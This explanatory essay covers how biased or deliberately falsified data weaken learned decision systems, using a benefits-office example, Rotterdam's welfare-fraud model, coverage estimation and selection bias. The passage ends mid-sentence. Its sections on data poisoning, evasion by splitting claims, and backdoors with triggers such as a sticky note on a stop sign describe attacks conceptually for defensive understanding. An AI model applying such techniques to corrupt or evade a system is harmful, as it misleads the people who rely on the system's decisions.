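# Biased and falsified data as a weakness of learned decision systems

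## How a system learns to decide from data, and where the data can go wrong

A learned decision system is software whose rule for deciding cases comes from examples rather than a programmer. Developers collect past cases, attach an answer to each, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The software then applies the rule to new cases. Examples include spam filters, road-sign readers in cars, and some of the tools governments use to choose which benefit claims to check. The collected examples are the training data, and the answer attached to each, such as "fraud" or "stop sign", is its label. The information the finished system receives about a new case is its input data.

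Because the system learns its rule from examples, a fault in the examples can become a fault in the rule. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, states that anyone who can tamper with the examples can change how the system decides. Careless or lopsided data collection can do the same by accident.

### Fitting a rule and testing it

Take a benefits office with 200 decided claims on file, 100 genuine and 100 fraudulent. The genuine claims average 100 (the currency does not matter) and the fraudulent ones average 300. The office's learning algorithm does a single calculation, placing a cutoff halfway between the two averages:

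cutoff = (100 + 300) / 2 = 200

The system flags any claim above 200 and passes the rest. Training consisted only of setting this threshold from the records, and different records would have produced a different number. Nobody at the office judged 200 to be a suspicious amount.

Before relying on the rule, the office needs to know how often the rule is wrong. Testing it on the same 200 claims would overstate its accuracy, because the algorithm chose the cutoff to fit them. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training and compare the rule's answers with the labels. If the office held back 50 other decided claims and the rule gets 45 of them right, its measured accuracy is 90 percent. Once the rule is in use, new claims arrive without labels. If the system flags a claim for 230, the office learns the right answer only if someone investigates.

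The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model to rank welfare recipients by risk of fraud. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, examines how it worked. The training data covered people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The model used 315 variables, including case workers' subjective assessments and even their comments on physical appearance. Its 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions, together produced a score between 0 and 1. Officials referred the highest-scoring 10 percent for investigation. The Dutch government's algorithm register, under *Reexamining benefit recipients*, dates the model from January 2017 to February 2022, although the city had already put it on hold in mid-2021.

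Rotterdam was not an isolated case. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that investigated it, has looked into welfare-fraud algorithms in five European countries. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier the department had told an MP, in a written answer under UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no such model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible because a model can choose which claims staff review without making the referral. But that choice also affects which claims ever get a reliable label.

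### Five stages, and who can reach the data at each

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security divide the life cycle of a learned system into planning, data collection, training, testing and operation. They acknowledge that real projects move back and forth between these stages. The newer NSA guidance uses six stages, splitting operation into deployment and monitoring.

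During planning, developers specify which inputs they expect, how often each kind will occur (the distribution), which unusual cases matter and how accurate the system must be. There may be no records to tamper with yet, but the developers decide who will handle them later and whether to start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has already trained on other data. If they do, the supplier's data have shaped the system before the office adds any claims of its own.

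More people can tamper with data during collection than at any other stage. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, traces data from the outside world, sometimes through data brokers, into the developer's systems, and points out that anyone with access along the way can change, delete or add records. At the claims office, those people are the claimants who filled in the forms, the investigators who supplied the labels and any contractor who typed up the files. Berghoff and colleagues think an office that gathers its own data has more control but must still check its labelling staff and any automatic labelling routine. An office that buys data can use cryptography to confirm that nobody altered them in transit, but this cannot detect data that were already wrong when the seller sent them. Berghoff and colleagues cite data sets in which as many as 30 percent of the labels may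 be wrong even without an attacker.

By the training stage, the data are stored on the developers' machines or on rented cloud servers. Fewer people have access to them, but those who do can add false records, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or overwrite the finished rule. Herpig notes that the data may already have passed their quality checks, so a change made at this stage can go undetected. Each retraining gives bad data another chance to enter. If the office refits its cutoff every year on the latest claims, last year's claimants influence this year's cutoff.

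Whoever assembles the test set and chooses the measure of success can influence the result of a test. Berghoff and colleagues want the evaluation repeated after every round of training, whenever the model is built into a larger IT system, and whenever surrounding conditions change. They stress that even then, a good score gives only "heuristic guarantees", not formal proof that the system is correct.

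Once a system is in use, its input data come largely from the people or objects it assesses. A claimant writes the amount on the claim form, and anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. Other software around the model can also alter its inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. Some systems keep learning from their users, so their input data also become training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay did this, and users' messages corrupted its later conversations.

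Attackers can often corrupt data without breaking into a system. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) list eleven kinds of deliberate attack and assess whether each violates access rights in the usual technical sense. By their account, contaminating training data and manipulating inputs do not, because the attacker submits data through the same channel as everybody else.

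### Error and intent, in training and in use

The data can be faulty in the examples a system learns from or in the facts of a new case, and in either place the fault can be accidental or deliberate.

- Biased training data are examples that differ systematically from the cases the system will decide, without anyone having intended it. If investigators open files only on large claims, the recorded frauds might average 400 instead of 300, and the office's cutoff lands at 250.
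- Falsified training data are examples that someone has deliberately inserted or altered to change what the system learns, a practice known as data poisoning. A clerk who slips in 25 invented "genuine" claims of 600 each lifts the genuine average from 100 to 200, and the cutoff lands at 250.
- Biased input data are facts about new cases that a form, sensor or procedure gets wrong in a consistent direction, again without intent. A form that counts 60 of rent twice turns an honest claim of 150 into one of 210, and the system flags it.
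- Falsified input data are facts about a new case that someone deliberately alters so that the finished system decides it wrongly, which is evasion. A fraudster splits a claim of 300 into two claims of 150, and both pass.

The first two examples produce the same cutoff, 250, so we can't tell from the number alone whether it came from the investigators' habit or a dishonest clerk. Herpig distinguishes accidents from attacks by intent, and adds that a robust system has to withstand both, though the defences may differ. They differ because an attacker can adapt. The office can permanently correct the investigators' habit by opening files on small claims as well, but a clerk who learns of a new check can work around it.

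According to the NSA guidance, a gradual change in a system's performance points to drift, meaning that the world has changed since the data were collected, while an abrupt change points to tampering. This is a reasonable first guess, but it would miss slow tampering, such as a clerk adding two invented claims a month for a year.

Bias also differs from random error. Under the definition the NSA guidance adopts, bias distorts a result systematically, while random error may distort a result on one occasion but balances out on average. Suppose a tired typist gets all 200 amounts wrong, but the errors are too high about as often as too low, and by about as much. The averages barely move, and the cutoff stays close to 200. The clerk's 25 records shift the cutoff by 50 because their errors all go in the same direction. The number of wrong records is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

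### Spoiling the whole rule, or only chosen decisions

People who falsify training data may want the system to fail generally, which the security literature calls an attack on availability. Or they may want to change only particular decisions, which is called an attack on integrity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes the first as indiscriminate damage across all cases and the second as damage to a small set of targets.

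General damage can be severe. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a medical data set for choosing doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant. Malicious records made up 8 percent of the data and changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients. But Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal general damage, because accuracy drops so far.

A chosen decision is harder to plant in the claims office because the office's rule has only one input, the size of the claim. To get a fraudulent claim of 300 passed, an attacker must push the cutoff to 300, which also passes every other claim up to that amount. If the rule also used the bank receiving the payment, and were flexible enough to treat one bank differently from the rest, the attacker could insert a batch of large claims, all labelled "genuine" and all payable to one obscure bank. The refitted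 rule might then pass large claims to that bank while deciding everything else as before. This is a backdoor, a planted response that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a system that reads an ordinary stop sign correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100.

If three claims in 10,000 go wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. Berghoff and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which an attacker can degrade the system on a single class, such as stop signs, that makes up only a small part of the test set. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal that attack, but not the sticky note, unless the test set happened to include one.

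### Why a test from the same source misses the fault

Berghoff and colleagues require the test set to be independent of the training set, and the NSA guidance asks that the two not overlap. Both are right, because keeping the sets apart stops a system from scoring well merely by memorising its examples, but the two sets can still come from the same source.

In the earlier example, investigators look only at large claims, and the rule flags claims above 250. The held-out frauds come from the same investigators, so they also average around 400, and nearly all exceed 250. The rule catches these and gets an excellent score. In operation it misses a fraudulent claim of 220, but the test set contains no such fraud to reveal the error. Worse, if some uninvestigated frauds are labelled "genuine" in the files, the test counts passing them as correct.

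Braun and colleagues call Rotterdam's training data unrepresentative of the city's benefit recipients as a whole, and the labels existed only for people whom the city had investigated. Testing the model on more files of the same kind could show how well it matched past investigations, but not how it would do on everyone else.

A backdoor can pass the test in two ways. If the attacker inserts the false records before the split, some of them end up in the test set with their false labels, so the planted response counts as correct. If the attacker inserts them after the split, the test set almost certainly contains no trigger, so the planted response never appears. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that a backdoored model performs well on most inputs, including those its user has held out for checking.

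Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, described the underlying assumption at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019). Conceptually, a learned system will work if the cases it meets come from the same distribution as its training data. Papernot added that machine-learning researchers tend to measure average performance, while someone concerned with security may care more about the worst case. A test set estimates average performance on cases like those collected, but an attacker can choose which case the system meets.

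### No faulty line of code

When ordinary software goes wrong, a programmer can usually find the mistaken instruction in the code and correct it. Suppose an auditor tries this at the claims office after the cutoff has moved to 250. The program averages the genuine claims, averages the frauds, and sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages. The auditor will find no mistake in the code, because the fault is in the records. To find it, the auditor has to know something about claims that the program does not contain.

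The Belfer Center at Harvard says that ordinary cyberattacks exploit bugs or human mistakes in code, whereas attacks on AI exploit inherent limitations of the algorithms "that currently cannot be fixed". That last claim is slightly too strong for falsified training data, because recalculating from clean records would bring the cutoff back to 200. But the office would first have to work out which records to remove, and rewriting the code would not correct the cutoff.

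Anyone can read the claims office's rule because it is a single number. The neural networks that Berghoff and colleagues tabulate have between about 60,000 and about 345 million adjustable numbers, and no one can translate those into reasons. They write that attacks on such systems can essentially be detected only from incorrect behaviour, which may itself be hard to notice, and not by inspecting the model. Herpig adds that an attack that goes unnoticed at first will be very difficult to discover later.

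The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) finds that many risks to AI data are common to all data, and that access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption can reduce them. Poisoning is one of the exceptions, because it requires filtering the data themselves, which existing measures do not cover well. Access controls can keep outsiders out of a database, but they do not stop a clerk with authorized access from entering false records or a fraudster from submitting a false claim.

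## Why a data collection only approximates full coverage

Even if nobody has tampered with the claims office's files and every label is correct, the files contain only the claims that came in, and the next claimant's circumstances may resemble none of them. Coverage is the share of the cases a system may meet that its data contain or closely resemble. That share depends on whether we count every possible kind of case equally or weight each kind by how often it occurs. If the kinds of claim an office has missed are rare, it could have seen only a tenth of all possible kinds and still have seen the kinds that make up 97 percent of what arrives.

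### Counting the possible inputs

Berghoff and colleagues count the possible inputs to LeNet-5, an early neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel. That makes 28 × 28 × 8 = 6,272 bits, so there are 2^6272 possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. The colour images used by later networks, at 224 by 224 pixels, take 1,204,224 bits each. Forms have the same problem on a smaller scale. Twenty yes/no questions allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different sets of answers, so 10,000 claims can cover less than 1 percent of them. Rotterdam's model had 315 variables, far more than the 20 in this example.

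Almost all of those 2^6272 images look like random grey static. Images of real digits occupy a tiny part of the space, and within that part, images that differ only slightly usually show the same digit. Learning is possible because the algorithm needs examples only from that part, and one example of a 7 can stand in for many slightly different 7s. This is also why the definition of coverage includes cases that the data "closely resemble".

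Outside that region, the finished rule still returns an answer. A digit reader given a letter from another alphabet will output a digit, although no training example bears on the choice. At the National Academies workshop, Papernot said that a large part of the possible inputs has probably never been modelled, so some inputs will get random output. A later section covers attackers who deliberately search for such inputs. For honest inputs, the important factor is how often they fall outside the data.

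### The chance that the next case is new

Statisticians have had an estimate of this since the 1950s. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagined a naturalist who catches animals at random and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. He credited the key formula to Alan Turing, and it now carries both names:

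chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of records)

Say the claims office has 10,000 claims on file and sorts them into kinds by household, housing and source of income. If 300 kinds appear exactly once, an estimated 300 / 10,000, or 3 percent, of new claims will be of a kind the files do not contain.

Of the 10,000 claims in the files, 300 are each the only one of their kind. A claim picked at random from the files therefore has a 3 percent chance of being of a different kind from the other 9,999, and the next claim to arrive has almost the same chance of being of a new kind. Lee and Böhme (2024) recount in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the formula is, on average, exactly correct for a sample one record smaller than the one in hand.

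The 3 percent is a share of future claims, and the number of missing kinds is still unknown. There might be 300 kinds that each make up one claim in 10,000, or 30,000 kinds that each make up one in a million. Efron and Thisted (1976) faced this problem with Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which occur only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more, and added that no upper bound is possible.

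Good assumes a random sample from the population in question. If the files cover only claims that somebody chose to investigate, the 3 percent applies only to the next investigated claim. The estimate also depends on how finely the office sorts claims into kinds. If it treats every exact amount and address as a separate kind, every claim is unique and the estimate is 100 percent. If it sorts only into "above 200" and "200 or less", the estimate is zero. A coverage figure therefore means little without the definition of a kind behind it.

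The estimate can also be wrong by chance. Lee and Böhme report that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many records. At 10,000 records, the guaranteed margin in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is still about 5 percentage points, though typical errors are much smaller. Errors are larger in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question fifteen times. The answers fall into six meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimate is 3 / 15, or 20 percent. If one of those three answers had instead matched a more common meaning, the estimate would have been 13 percent.

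Very small gaps are harder to estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the missing share is reliable in relative terms for every possible distribution, however many records there are. An office that needs to tell a gap of one in 10,000 from one in a million therefore has to assume something about how the rare kinds are distributed.

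The Good–Toulmin estimator forecasts how many new kinds further collecting will turn up. For a doubling of the records, it takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If those numbers are 300, 120, 50 and 30, the forecast is 300 − 120 + 50 − 30 = 200 new kinds, ignoring kinds seen more than four times. For larger expansions, the formula multiplies the terms by successive powers of the ratio of new records to existing ones. If the office adds three times as many records as it already has, the sum becomes 900 − 1,080 + 1,350 − 2,430 = −1,260, which is impossible. Vipulanandan and colleagues describe the method as sound up to a doubling and potentially unstable beyond it.

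A system can sometimes handle a new kind of case correctly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) discusses the distinction between arbitrary facts, which a system can learn only by observing them, and systematic facts, which follow from a rule. A person can add 4,817 and 2,236 without having seen that sum before, but a birthday is an arbitrary fact because nothing about a person's name determines it. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in a language model's training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. In the claims office, a rule determines whether a payment exceeds the legal maximum, but whether a particular bank account belongs to a fraud ring is closer to an arbitrary fact.

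### When no test has failed yet

Suppose an office checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For the office, the failure rate could still be up to 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 wrong decisions a year if it makes 100,000.

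The same arithmetic in reverse shows how large a collection must be to include a rare kind. If a kind makes up one claim in 100,000, the office needs about 300,000 randomly drawn claims to be 95 percent sure of recording it at least once.

Self-driving cars would need an unmanageable amount of test driving. In the United States, there is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, because showing a modest improvement takes far more driving than ruling out a large deterioration. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. The paper concludes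 that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that this calculation is based only on a car's mileage. Anyone who builds such a car already has other reasons to think it safe, so the better question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. The objection is fair, and it lowers the number of miles needed. But the contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and the answer now depends heavily on how good the earlier reasons were.

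The rule also assumes that the tests come from the same mix of conditions as later use. Three hundred million miles driven on dry motorways are weak evidence of how a system will perform in snow. Mileage does not show which conditions are missing, so developers need a way to list them.

### Combinations of two or three attributes

Researchers at NIST developed such a list for testing ordinary software. It rests on a compromise. Nobody can collect every combination of every attribute, but it may be feasible to collect every combination of any two, or any three. Combinatorial coverage is the share of these smaller combinations that a data set contains. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, explain it with four tests of four yes/no attributes. Here is their pattern with attributes from the claims office:

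| Claim | New claimant | Rents | Self-employed | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Four attributes form six pairs, and each pair can take four values (no/no, no/yes, yes/no, yes/yes), which makes 24 combinations. The four claims contain 19 of them, or 79 percent. The five missing combinations are a new claimant who rents, a new claimant who is self-employed, a new claimant without a joint account, a renter who is an employee, and a self-employed person who owns a home. The last two gaps are especially harmful because they mean that renting and self-employment always occur together in these records. If claims 2 and 4 turn out to be fraudulent, no algorithm can tell from the files which of the two attributes matters.

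Coverage falls quickly as the combinations get larger. The same four claims contain 15 of the 32 possible combinations of three attributes (47 percent) and 4 of the 16 combinations of all four (25 percent). *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites tests that engineers wrote by hand for the train maker Bombardier Transportation. On average, these covered 78.6 percent of two-way combinations, 57 percent of three-way ones and 13 percent of six-way ones. Even large collections miss some two-way combinations. Engineers had written 7,489 tests for one spacecraft's software, which had 82 settings, but only 82 percent of the pairs of settings had all their combinations tested (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*).

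Covering combinations of only two or three attributes assumes that failures rarely depend on more. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary software, where Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker point to a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies the idea to neural networks, lists this as an assumption of the method. There is less reason to rely on it for learned systems, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) give one reason why counting the combinations covered can itself mislead. If ordinary software fails on some combination, a single test containing it will expose the fault, but a learned system adjusts its rule through repeated examples, and a combination that appears once among thousands may have no effect on it. A system can therefore fail to learn many pairs even when its training set contains all of them.

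*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that someone must also group amounts, ages and dates into a limited set of values before counting combinations. If the office divides amounts into "200 or less" and "above 200", a recorded claim for 210 also counts as covering a claim for 2,100. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker add that the total depends on which combinations people believe can occur. Excluding a combination from the total as impossible raises the score, even if that combination can occur.

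### The claim that "n = all"

Advocates of very large data collections sometimes respond to concerns about coverage with the slogan "n = all", meaning that when the sample is the whole population, nothing remains to be estimated. This is true only if everyone is in the records, the records match what happened, and future cases resemble past ones. Data gathered from a website or an app do not meet the first condition, because they leave out everyone who does not use it. The argument is much harder to dismiss when the data come from a complete government register.

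Even a national benefits register that held all ten million claims from the past ten years would leave out people who were entitled to a benefit but never applied. A system meant to find these people would have no examples to learn from. The labels would also be incomplete because, as in Rotterdam, only investigated claims would have a reliable one.

A register with no missing entries can still be wrong, because it holds what people reported, as of the day they reported it. If a couple separate in March and inform the office in June, the register lists them as a couple for three months after they separate. A system trained on data from those months will learn that separated people living apart are couples.

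Even if every entry is accurate and every claim has a reliable label, the register is complete ("n = all") only for questions about the past. The office can state exactly how many of last year's claims exceeded 250. But the system is meant for future claims, and for that purpose the ten million past claims are a sample of those that people's circumstances can produce. By Good's formula, if 30,000 kinds appear exactly once in the register, about 0.3 percent of new claims, or 3,000 in the next million, will be of an unseen kind. This estimate assumes that next year resembles the last ten, but a new benefit or a recession would change the mix of claims, as the next section discusses.

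The register removes the gaps that arise when someone chooses which claims to keep, and its 0.3 percent is much better than the 3 percent of the smaller files. But size alone should not get the credit. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe two collections of satellite images, one of 21,151 and the other of 10,849, in which a model has to decide whether a picture contains an aircraft. A model trained on the larger collection lost accuracy on the smaller one, while a model trained on the smaller collection did just as well on the larger.

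Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, had introduced a measure that accounts for this odd result: the share of combinations in one data set that are absent from another. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) formally defines it to be 0 when the training data contain every combination in the test data, and 1 when they contain none. The smaller image collection held about 98 percent of the combinations in the larger, but the larger held only about 88 percent of those in the smaller. This shows that doubling the number of records need not widen what they cover, though one pair of data sets cannot show that the measure always predicts performance.

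### Simulated data, added rare cases and better measurement

When real cases are missing, developers can create artificial ones. Berghoff and colleagues describe two common methods: transforming existing records in ways that should leave the answer unchanged, and generating new records from scratch. Tilting a picture of a stop sign by a few degrees produces a new image whose label is certain, because a tilted stop sign is still a stop sign. Artificial data work well in this case and fill gaps that would be expensive to fill with new photographs.

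Filling gaps with invented records is harder when no rule supplies the label. The claims office could invent a claim from a self-employed new claimant who rents and has no joint account. That record would contain three of the five missing pairs and raise the table's two-way coverage from 79 to 92 percent. But somebody has to label it, and if no such claim has ever come in, the label is the inventor's guess, which the algorithm then learns. Coverage rises by the same amount whether the guess is right or wrong.

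Simulations also tend to omit what their designers did not think of. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of a small driving simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. Counting combinations exposes that gap, and the designers can then add the scene, but the count does not show whether the simulated glare resembles real glare. Berghoff and colleagues, writing about simulated attacks on systems such as self-driving cars, consider it impossible to foresee and correctly simulate every condition, and mention viewing angles, dirt on sensors and temperature. Counting combinations cannot expose a gap in a condition that nobody has listed as an attribute.

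Collecting more real examples of rare cases avoids the guessed label, and a coverage measure can help developers decide which to collect. In follow-up work on the aircraft images, researchers retrained a model with a few pictures from the new region. Pictures chosen because they contained missing combinations improved accuracy more than the same number chosen at random. Berghoff and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes need to over-represent unusual cases in this way, even though the data then no longer match real-world proportions. However, the effects of doing so are hard to predict. Lanus, Lee and colleagues varied how unevenly combinations appeared in one public data set and trained several standard algorithms on it. Uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always cancel the effect. They call this a pilot study, and more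 data sets are needed to learn when each outcome occurs.

Complete coverage is possible when the set of possible cases is fixed and known. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studies artificial tasks of this kind. It proves how many randomly drawn examples are enough to cover every case with high probability, and shows that for most versions of the task a slightly smaller set will very probably miss something. The proof needs a fixed list of cases to draw from, and no such list exists for benefit claims or road scenes.

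*M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about pictures, points out that what a coverage score of 100 percent guarantees depends on how the testers divide up the attributes. Suppose they can apply five types of disturbance to a picture, each at four strengths, and do the same to the question. If they treat each of the 20 picture variants and 20 question variants as a single value, covering every pair takes 20 × 20 = 400 tests. If they treat type and strength as separate attributes, 25 tests are enough. Both sets reach full two-way coverage, but the smaller one leaves out 375 of the 400 combinations. Another popular measure of coverage is how many of a neural network's internal units the tests activate, but *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that activating more of them need not uncover more defects. It therefore scores a set of tests by the failures they expose on questions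 that the system answers correctly without any disturbance.

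## How unrepresentative data and biased records distort decisions

The claims office could hold a record of every kind of claim and still learn a bad rule. Some claims may be more likely than others to reach the files, which is selection bias. A label may not measure what the office wants to know, as when "fraud" really means "an investigator found a mistake". The files may accurately record decisions that were unfair when officials made them. And the world may change after the office has collected its data, which is drift. These faults need different repairs. Collecting data more widely can correct selection bias, for example, but not a label that measures the wrong thing.

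### Large families at the claims office

Suppose one genuine claim in five comes from a large family, but the office's files include none of these families. Their genuine claims average 250, against 100 for everyone else, because they have more people to support. Because the office fitted its rule without them, the rule flags any claim above 200. If genuine claims within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 45, the rule flags about 87 percent of those from large families and about 1 percent of those from everyone else.

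Adding the missing families to the files only partly corrects the rule. Suppose they also account for a fifth of the frauds, and their fraudulent claims average 450. With complete files, the genuine average is 130, the fraud average is 330 and the cutoff is 230. The rule still flags about two thirds of the honest large families, because it applies one cutoff to everyone and smaller households dominate both averages. If the rule can also use family size, it can set a separate cutoff for large families at (250 + 450) / 2 = 350, and their rate of false flags falls to about 1 percent as well. The office therefore needs both the missing records, to calculate the separate cutoff, and a rule that can take family size into account.

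### What half a population is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the damage that selection bias does to an average:

average in the records − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the records, and σ is the standard deviation of the value in the whole population. The term ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the value. It is zero if high and low values are equally likely to be recorded.

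The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the records came about, provided the recorded values are true. The error of the recorded average equals the covariance between the value and whether it was recorded (1 or 0), divided by the share recorded, f. That covariance is the correlation between the two variables times their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the recording variable is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f) / f).

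The example of the large families can serve as a check on the formula. The files contain 80 percent of genuine claims, so the square root is √(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5. The standard deviation of all genuine claims is 75. The correlation is −0.8, which is negative because the missing claims are the large ones. The product is −0.8 × 0.5 × 75 = −30, which equals the recorded average of 100 minus the true average of 130.

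Suppose the office has recorded half of a population and the correlation is only 0.05. The square root is 1, so the average is off by 0.05σ. The average of a random sample of n people typically misses by about σ/√n, which equals 0.05σ when n is 400. Recording half of any large population with this bias therefore gives an average about as accurate as a random sample of 400 would, even if the half contains 5 million records from a population of 10 million. A correlation of 0.05 is slight. If half of all claims contained a mistake, the office would have recorded 52.5 percent of the mistaken claims and 47.5 percent of the correct ones.

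Meng's work began when an agency asked whether to trust a survey of 5 percent of the population or an administrative data set covering 80 percent. If the correlation between being in the administrative data set and the value being measured is 0.05, that data set estimates the population average about as accurately as a random sample of about 1,600 people. A truly random 5 percent sample of a population of 10 million would include 500,000 people, so it would be much more accurate. However, few real surveys are truly random, because some people refuse to answer.

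*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes the correlation as the only one of the three terms that an analyst can control. But the office cannot calculate it from its own files, which contain only recorded people, so it needs an outside figure for comparison. Ordinary margins of error shrink as records accumulate, whether or not the records are biased, so they cannot be used to detect the problem. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox", in which having more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

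The formula applies directly to the claims office because its cutoff comes from two averages. Meng left predictions about individuals for a sequel, so the figure of 400 does not measure the accuracy of a system with hundreds of variables.

### Three vaccination surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of adults with an independent record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses in the United States. Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from active Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 per wave from the households on its list for which it had a phone number or email address, about 81 percent of the total. Axios-Ipsos collected only about 1,000 per wave, but Ipsos had recruited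 its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them.

By mid-May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, the Household Pulse survey by 14 and the Axios-Ipsos survey by 4.2. Using Meng's formula, Bradley and colleagues calculated that a week of Facebook responses in April was only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The CDC's counts also had errors, but the analysis allowed for errors of up to 10 percent, which could account for at most 10 of the 17 points.

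Axios-Ipsos did well because it had put more effort into contacting people who are hard to reach, not because it was small. Two of the three other small and medium-sized surveys that the team checked also missed the CDC figure.

### When reweighting helps

The usual remedy for an under-recorded group is to count each of its records more heavily. Suppose large families supply 5 of the office's 100 genuine records when they should supply 20. The office gives each of the five a weight of 4 and each of the other 95 a weight of 80/95, or about 0.84. The weighted average is 130, which is correct. But those five records now carry a fifth of the total weight, and by the standard formula the 100 weighted records give only about as much precision as 68 unweighted ones. If the files contain no large families, perhaps because a filter has discarded unusual records, weighting cannot correct the average.

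Reweighting also assumes that the recorded members of a group resemble the unrecorded ones. Household Pulse, which adjusted for education and race, still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. To separate the effects of weighting and recruitment, Bradley and colleagues took one Axios-Ipsos wave and adjusted it only for age and gender, as Delphi-Facebook did. The reweighted wave overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook in the same period, so most of the difference came from recruitment. Political leaning may explain some of the remaining error, but census agencies may not ask about it, and researchers cannot adjust for a trait that is not in the data.

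Election polls can also be unrepresentative. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 US presidential election. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, yet Trump voters were less likely to take part. The correlation between voting for Trump and taking part was only about −0.0044, but it made the 4,222 responses from Texas as informative as a random sample of 19 people, and the 88 from Wyoming as informative as a random sample of 17.

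Weighting by actual votes largely removed the error, but this is possible only after an election. Chooi used the correlation measured in the 2016 edition of the survey to estimate the error and then subtracted it, which cut the typical error in Trump's state results from 13 to 5 percentage points. This worked because the two elections had similar biases, and Chooi warns that future ones may not.

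### When the label measures something else

A complete and representative data set can still have the wrong labels. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict health costs.

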